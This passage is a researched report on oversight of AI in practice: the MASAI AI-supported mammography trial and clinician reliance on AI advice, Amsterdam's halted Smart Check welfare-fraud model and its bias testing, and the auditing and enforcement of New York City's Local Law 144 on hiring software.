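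This system works best for faults that people notice. The recalls and early alerts in the FDA log for summer 2026 mostly concern products such as heart pumps, ventilators, catheters and surgical kits. Staff notice immediately when a ventilator stops, but a tumour that software missed may not be found until two years later. The miss then looks like human error, because a radiologist signed the report. A low number of reports about image-reading AI is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

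The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices in use. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure the devices' real-world performance. Some stakeholders think the FDA's existing powers are enough.

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is hard to sustain where breast radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021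 and December 2022.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher. It attached a further warning to roughly the top 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was obviously false. In either group, a radiologist could send a difficult case to a meeting where two colleagues decided together.

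By design, radiologists could see the AI's score from the start, but its marks stayed hidden. They were instructed to turn the marks on only at the end of the reading, so they had to search the image themselves before seeing where the AI had found something. The score was meant to influence their reading, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". A low score should make radiologists less inclined to raise a false alarm, and a high score should make them look harder.

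Because most women's scans would no longer get a second reader, the researchers set a minimum detection rate for safety. AI-supported screening had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the programme's usual five, according to Healthcare in Europe. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported that an interim analysis of about 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and that the trial continued.

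### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They reported the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
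|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false positives. Screening caught 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group, a sensitivity of 80.5%.

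The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore passed, fairly narrowly, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. ecancer overstated the result when it reported that the method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

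The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for longer than that. Some would have turned up at the next screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have harmed the woman. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers than the control group. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

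Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose scans carried the software's strongest warning. If they had recalled every woman with a score of 10, they would have called back about 3,800 women instead of 1,110, most of them needlessly. The false-positive rate barely changed, in large part because the radiologists were willing to overrule the AI.

It is less clear how well these results would apply elsewhere. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in one country, and most of its sixteen radiologists were experienced. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each scan, according to a doctor interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026). They have no second reading to drop, so most of the saving in work would disappear. An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, cites non-randomised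 studies that also found more cancers with AI. In one of them, detection rose by 17% and reading work fell by 34%.

### When the AI is wrong

MASAI measured the combined effect of the software, the radiologists and the rule for sharing out scans, so it did not isolate the effect of bad advice from the software. Dratsch and colleagues tested that in 2023 by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category of suspicion that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

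Because the researchers controlled the suggestions, the experiment is good evidence that wrong advice causes errors, even among experts. It can't show how often this happens in a clinic, because the AI's planted errors were frequent, no patient was at risk, and the radiologists saw the AI's answer before reaching their own.

A large effect of this kind is compatible with a good result in MASAI. Suppose an experienced radiologist would choose the right category 75% of the time without AI. With the experiment's rates, and with *w* as the share of suggestions that are wrong, the advice helps if

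82 − 36*w* > 75

which means that *w* must be below about 0.19. An inexperienced radiologist with the same unaided accuracy would benefit only if fewer than about 8% of the suggestions were wrong. The doctors who most need help can tolerate the fewest mistakes from the tool.

Later research has not found an easy remedy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of nine main studies, describes a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial in the review, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

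The MASAI team is now looking for the same effects in its own data. In AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said the researchers are running the software on the control group's scans. They can then check whether radiologists who see a low score raise fewer false alarms than those reading similar scans without a score, and whether radiologists who see a high score miss fewer cancers. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in hindsight.

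### Skill when the AI is switched off

Doctors may also get worse at working without the software. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel on live video. AI helps while it is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't.

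In 2025, researchers in Poland reported that after four centres began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without it. The drop is worrying because it involved real patients and working doctors. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who had never used AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal for further research. The study can't show how long such a loss lasts or whether it also affects radiologists.

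The MASAI trial offers a little evidence on whether using AI dulls radiologists' own skills. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read scans with or without AI, so the same people worked in both groups. If using AI had quickly dulled their skills, they should have found fewer cancers in the control group, which would also have made the AI look better than it was. They found 5.0 per 1,000, the programme's usual rate. That counts against a large, rapid loss of skill, but the trial recruited women for only 20 months, and the radiologists kept practising without AI throughout, which they would not do in a clinic that uses it on every scan.

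Radiologists in such a clinic still need to be able to read images without AI because the software can fail. In MASAI, Transpara failed to analyse 342 examinations, and radiologists read them in the usual way. A hospital that has cut staff because of the lighter workload may struggle to handle such failures.

### What the hospital has to do

A regulator's clearance doesn't prove that a tool will work on a particular hospital's machines and patients. Sánchez cites an independent test of a sepsis prediction model already in clinical use. The model scored 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

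Local testing of a breast screening tool would mean running it on the hospital's own past mammograms, including those of women later diagnosed with cancer, before it influences any decisions. The hospital would then know roughly how many cancers the tool misses and how many scans it will send to two readers. MASAI shows why the second number needs checking. The manufacturer had calibrated the software to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group, but only 7.2% scored 10.

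After that, someone has to watch for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. The share of scans that score 10 is a useful early warning because it is available at once, while the proportion of recalled women who turn out to have cancer takes weeks or months to measure, and interval cancers take years. If the share of 10s jumps after a software update or after a new scanner arrives, the hospital should investigate before relying on the scores.

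Specific people need to be responsible for these checks and have time set aside for them, like the senior radiologist and safety officer in the head-scan example from Gaube and colleagues. The Stanford group commonly found AI tools unmonitored, which suggests that few radiology departments do this.

American mammography clinics are a partial exception because federal law regulates them directly. They must follow up positive mammograms, compare them with biopsy results and have a designated physician review the figures at least once a year. This gives them much of the data they need to check an AI tool, but the rule concerns the performance of the clinic and its doctors and doesn't require clinics to separate the software's mistakes from the radiologist's.

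Many regions in Sweden have started to introduce AI-supported screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* quotes Lång calling it "a rather low bar to get started", since a region only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. Installation is that simple, but checking each year that the software still works as it did in the trial takes more work.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

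Radiologists made the final decision on every scan in MASAI, and the law generally treats the decision as the radiologist's too. In a US malpractice case, the question is whether a reasonably competent radiologist would have seen the cancer. A low AI score doesn't excuse missing an obvious tumour. The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes, and for its own if it installed a tool without testing it or ignored signs that the tool was failing.

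Whether a patient can sue the manufacturer depends partly on how the device was authorized for sale. The US Supreme Court decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally does not block injury claims under state law, but held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many of them. Most AI devices have only 510(k) clearance, so their makers have less protection. The patient must still prove a defect, and one missed cancer doesn't prove one, because every detector misses some.

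Swedish patients can get compensation more easily. Healthcare providers must carry patient insurance, which can pay for avoidable injuries, including those from a missed diagnosis, without proof of negligence. The EU's new product liability rules may also help, since a patient whose cancer grows because defective software failed to detect it has suffered a physical injury.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a cancer is missed on a scan that the software scored 4 and one radiologist read as normal. A second radiologist might have caught it, but the screening programme had decided that scans with low scores would get only one reader. The radiologist may have read the scan competently, and the software may have performed as well as advertised. The programme is responsible for that risk because it chose the rule, and it can defend the choice only if its records show that screening under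 the rule misses no more cancers than double reading did.

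## Amsterdam's attempt to check its own welfare fraud algorithm

Welfare agencies use algorithms to choose whom to investigate, and the Dutch government has done serious harm this way. In the childcare benefits scandal, which became public in 2019, the national tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud among recipients. The authority treated dual nationality as a risk factor and wrongly demanded repayments from 2013 to 2019, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). It falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after an official investigation (*AI Debris*, 2026). A year earlier, a court in The Hague had ruled against SyRI, another national system for detecting welfare fraud, finding that the law behind it failed to balance fraud detection fairly against privacy (*Digital welfare fraud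 detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2025).

Officials in Amsterdam knew this history when they began designing their own system, Smart Check, in 2019. They wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and to find real problems in a larger share of the cases they investigated. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone overpaid has to return the money. The city projected that the system would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

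### How Smart Check screened applications

A caseworker normally reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates how much each characteristic raises or lowers a risk score, so staff can see why an application scored high. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

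The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If investigators had been harder on one group, the model could learn the same bias. The training cases were also unlike ordinary applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, investigators had labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the people they screened.

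In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city describes three steps that employees took after the model flagged an application. One enforcement employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city trained them and wrote instructions to counter automation bias.

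### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city tested whether the model was equally reliable for different groups of applicants, which depends on how one counts mistakes. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
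| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, while Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

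That choice has a cost, because the measures are linked:

false positive rate = false positive share ÷ share of the group with nothing to investigate

The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the Dutch figure, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. An imperfect model can be equal on both measures only if the groups have the same share of cases worth investigating.

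Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing one kind of bias is mathematically guaranteed to increase another. That is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, even though a model that wrongly flags some people cannot be equal on every measure when the groups differ in this way.

### The first tests and the reweighting

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

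The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite biases and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model's bias against migrants, the team reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. The published methodology gives the direction of the weights but no formula. The direction matches a standard method by Kamiran and Calders, which Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out as follows:

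weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) ÷ share of cases in the group with the label

Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, 300 of them from people with a non-Western nationality. Investigators labelled 200 of those 300 cases as worth investigating, along with 300 of the other 700, so half of all cases have the label. If the label were unrelated to nationality, half of the 300 non-Western cases, or 150, would have it.

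| | Actual cases | Cases expected if nationality made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Non-Western, nothing to investigate | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 350 | 1.17 |
| Western, nothing to investigate | 400 | 350 | 0.88 |

With these weights, both groups appear equally likely to deserve investigation, even though the labels are unchanged. The model is then less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

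In testing, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests showed it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. The bias against men, which the team had not tried to correct, remained.

Ionescu and colleagues show how such a correction can shift errors between groups unnoticed. They ran 3,000 simulations of a model that detects a condition such as an illness. When the condition was more common in a minority group, reweighting made the model miss more of that group's cases and give more positive results in the other group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. In a fraud check, the same shift would send fewer people from one group to investigators and more from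 the other.

### Outside advice and the welfare recipients' objection

The city asked for advice from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, whose contract cost €35,000. All three approved the project.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and their representatives, first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021 and called on the city to stop in March 2022. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud and objected to the lack of democratic control. It also considered it disproportionate to process so many people's data to find a small number of irregularities. The council estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

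The team removed age and some other variables but carried on. According to the platform's account, citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the project. That is true of the choice of variables, but the city rejected the council's main advice, which it had no obligation to follow. Members of the elected city council had even less say at that stage because they learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

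Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected before the pilot. He warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further division of the data leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes such biases harder to detect.

In the spring of 2023, the city entered Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch authorities describe the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes the register as a way to support public control of government algorithms. The entry lists the model's purpose, its data sources and the steps humans carry out, but it is a poor guide to how the model performed. In the latest version, from September 2025, the city marks the system as out of use but still describes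 it as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases. The pilot had cast doubt on both claims two years earlier.

### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
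|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Neither | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

Smart Check also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. Lighthouse Reports found that the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those caseworkers had chosen. Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the question of bias remained unresolved. On performance, Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it published its data and code, while the platform's account gives no figures.

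The platform may be right that the evidence of bias was inconclusive. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 160 people, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. Lighthouse Reports calls the gap by nationality substantial, so that gap may be less likely to be due to chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

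### Why the correction did not last

The excess of flags is easier to explain than the bias. Smart Check learned from data in which a much larger share of cases deserved investigation than among the ordinary applicants it then had to screen. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that deserve investigation and 10% of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications deserve it, the model makes 300 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. If only 70 deserve it, the same model makes 42 correct flags and 93 wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess by raising the 0.56 threshold.

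Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The team may have corrected too much. The weights removed a link between nationality and the investigators' labels, but the training cases came only from people the city had already chosen to investigate. If that link was weaker among ordinary applicants, the correction would have made Dutch applicants look riskier than they were.

Another difficulty is that the model's inputs did not include nationality, so the weights could work only through related characteristics such as addresses or earlier benefits. Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that fairness corrections have less predictable effects in such models. Leaving out nationality was a safeguard, but it may have made the reweighting less reliable.

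Neither explanation accounts for the results on sex. In testing, the model still wrongly flagged more men than women after the reweighting, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged more women. Either the new applicants differed from those in the test data, or investigators judged them differently, or the gap was partly chance. The city would have needed a longer pilot to find out which, and de Koning's team wanted about 12 more months.

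### How journalists audited the model without the personal data

Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023 and, to its surprise, received them at once. The Swedish social insurance agency had refused to give Lighthouse the code for its model. But Lighthouse could not tell from the code alone how Amsterdam's model had treated real applicants, and European data protection law prevented the city from sharing their records.

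The journalists therefore wrote the tests themselves and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals for how many people in each group the model had rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly cleared and wrongly cleared. The totals covered eight demographic characteristics, for the training, test and pilot data, and for the model before and after reweighting. The journalists could then calculate any of the fairness measures, including ones the city had not chosen, and so found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city's own analysis had missed.

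Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, the arrangement is the first of its kind. Other agencies could copy it, and there is a need for it because independent evaluations of public-sector AI in welfare and employment remain comparatively few, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026).

The method depends on the honesty and competence of the organisation under audit. Officials could have returned false numbers, though Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that they did. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own results, including the original split of its data into training and test cases. Its figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match those in its bias report. The broad findings were the same. A public authority with a legal right to inspect the records, such as the privacy regulator, could run the same code itself, which would remove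 most of the need for trust.

### Whether the city's oversight worked

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. On 17 April 2024, the council agreed to end the project. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus Deloitte's fee.

On one view, this is how oversight should work. The city decided in advance what would count as failure, tested the model on a limited number of people, found that it could not rule out discrimination, and stopped. The official who decided to stop had the power to do so and defended the decision in public. In Sweden, by contrast, the agency kept using its model for years after its supervisory body had found unequal treatment.

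De Zwart and the Participation Council think the city should never have run the pilot. Amnesty International (2023) argues that it is practically impossible to build such algorithms free of bias or discrimination. By itself, this would also be an argument against using caseworkers, because Amsterdam's were biased as well. The council's argument about proportionality is stronger. Even a perfectly fair model would have screened every applicant to find the few with serious errors, and no bias test can show whether that is justified. De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it.

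The pilot's results support the first view more than its critics allow, since testing caught the problem before the city adopted the model. They don't resolve the second objection, about whether to profile applicants at all. The elected council should have made that political decision before the city spent several years on development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said she and her colleagues were "being informed" about the pilot rather than asked to vote on it.

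Some of the people who built Smart Check complain instead about what replaced it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers whose biases the city had measured but not corrected. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

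## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

Amsterdam tested its welfare algorithm for bias voluntarily, but New York City's Local Law 144 makes such tests compulsory for employers that use certain kinds of hiring software. An independent auditor must check the software every year, and the employer must publish the results. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

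Few employers have published an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its software, so outsiders can't tell how many of those that haven't published one are breaking the law.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. The law covers such software only when it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

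If an employer combines a software score with an interview, the law applies when the score counts for 60% of the decision and the interview for 40%, but not when the same software's score counts for half.

An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year.
- The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the figures for each group and the date it began using the tool.
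- At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation, such as one for a disability. The rules don't require employers to offer a different process, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to look for another job. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nonetheless calls the ability to make this request a right to "opt out".

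People cannot audit a tool if they helped develop, sell or use it, or if they work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Auditors don't need a licence or the city's approval.

An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation. The law sets no pass mark for audits, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the agency's guidance for employers, confirms that a bad result does not oblige anyone to stop using a tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

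### How the audit measures bias

The audit compares how often different groups get through:

selection rate = people in the group who advance ÷ people in the group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Auditors calculate these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, they replace the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

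Under a long-standing rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. A ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't settle whether there was illegal discrimination. New York City requires audits to report the ratio but doesn't require it to reach 0.8. The city's example audit, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Ratios for such small groups can be unstable. Only three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, and if one more had, the ratio would have been 0.44.

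*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

Suppose another 40 people applied without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The audit must disclose that it left out 40 people, but the published ratio stays at 0.8, even though the true ratio depends on how many of the 40 were men or women and how many of each advanced.

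| The 40 unrecorded applicants | Women who advance | Men who advance | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 140 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| All men | 40 of 100 | 60 of 140 | 0.93 |
| Half women, half men, with equal success | 45 of 120 | 55 of 120 | 0.82 |

A reader of the audit could not draw up this table, because the law doesn't require the auditor to report how many of the 40 advanced. If all 40 were women, the ratio would be 0.57 if none advanced and 1.14 if all did, in which case women would be advancing at a higher rate than men. Auditors can't guess applicants' sex from their names, because DCWP forbids them to use inferred data.

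The scoring rate has a different weakness, since few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, women are less than half as likely as men to get an interview, a disparity the audit would not show.

### What the published audits contain

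Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They also used search engines and compared their list with other researchers' lists. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. One report disappeared before they could check its data.

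The researchers found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits because one report can cover several tools or jobs. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates the gap in auditing, since tracking software doesn't always score people and not every large company hires in New York.

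In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was recorded for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming, for each group in turn, that all the applicants with missing data belonged to it. On that assumption, which they accept is extreme, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure would be 28%. Both percentages show that a published ratio above 0.8 is often weak evidence that a tool doesn't discriminate, though neither is an estimate of how many tools do.

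Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, which the law calls historical data. This is a strength of the law, because such records show how a tool behaves in use, and the live pilot in Amsterdam exposed biases that earlier tests had missed. An auditor may use test data instead if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of reports did. DCWP sets no requirements for test data. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which will show no bias on average, however the tool treats real people. Another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

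The law also allows auditors to pool real records from several employers. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by the vendor HireVue appeared to share some identical results. Pooling gives larger samples, but each employer can set its own cut-off score, so a pooled result may reveal little about the company that posts it.

Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. The city's template has 23 groups, and a small group can easily fall below 0.8 by chance, so the low ratios don't prove widespread bias. The audits don't rule it out either. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

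Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the tool and so no longer needed an audit. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring software, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the findings.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues studied the law from a job seeker's point of view. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. With later checks and replies from employers, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

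The students often struggled to find what they were looking for among privacy notices, diversity statements and financial audits. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not apply to its tool.

The researchers found no audit online for about 95% of these employers, but that doesn't show that all of them were breaking the law. An employer may have no audit online because it uses no such software, or because it gives the software's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have withheld a bad result, or posted a good one where the researchers couldn't find it. Employers may also have emailed the required notices to applicants instead of posting them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell whether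 an employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Researchers can't calculate a compliance rate from the audits they find without knowing how many employers should have published one.

The team also asked the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but no outsider could check, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight a company gives a score in its internal discussions.

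Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. In the Cornell sample, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that four-fifths threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

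An employer with a poor audit result has a financial reason not to publish it, unless somebody is checking for compliance. The fines for using a tool every day without a published audit could reach a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that much, the expected cost is about $5,500. Publishing the result, however, gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost the employer more.

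### What the State Comptroller found

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The New York State Comptroller audited this approach for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general information line, to file complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt). The agency's website gave no clear instructions for complaints about hiring software either.

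DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had agreed to provide technical help. Nobody has tested the 17 potential violations in a hearing, but the difference is too large to be explained by borderline cases.

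A more basic limitation was that DCWP took the 32 names from lists, compiled by Cornell and the ACLU, of companies already known to have published audits. DCWP could therefore find badly done audits but not companies that had never published one.

In the agency's defence, its then commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that DCWP was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues", and that the previous city government had given it no new resources for the law. The *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) also mentions that the agency had received few complaints. Lack of money explains the small number of investigations, but not why staff left free expert help unused. Few complaints are also weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted.

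### What the agency has changed since

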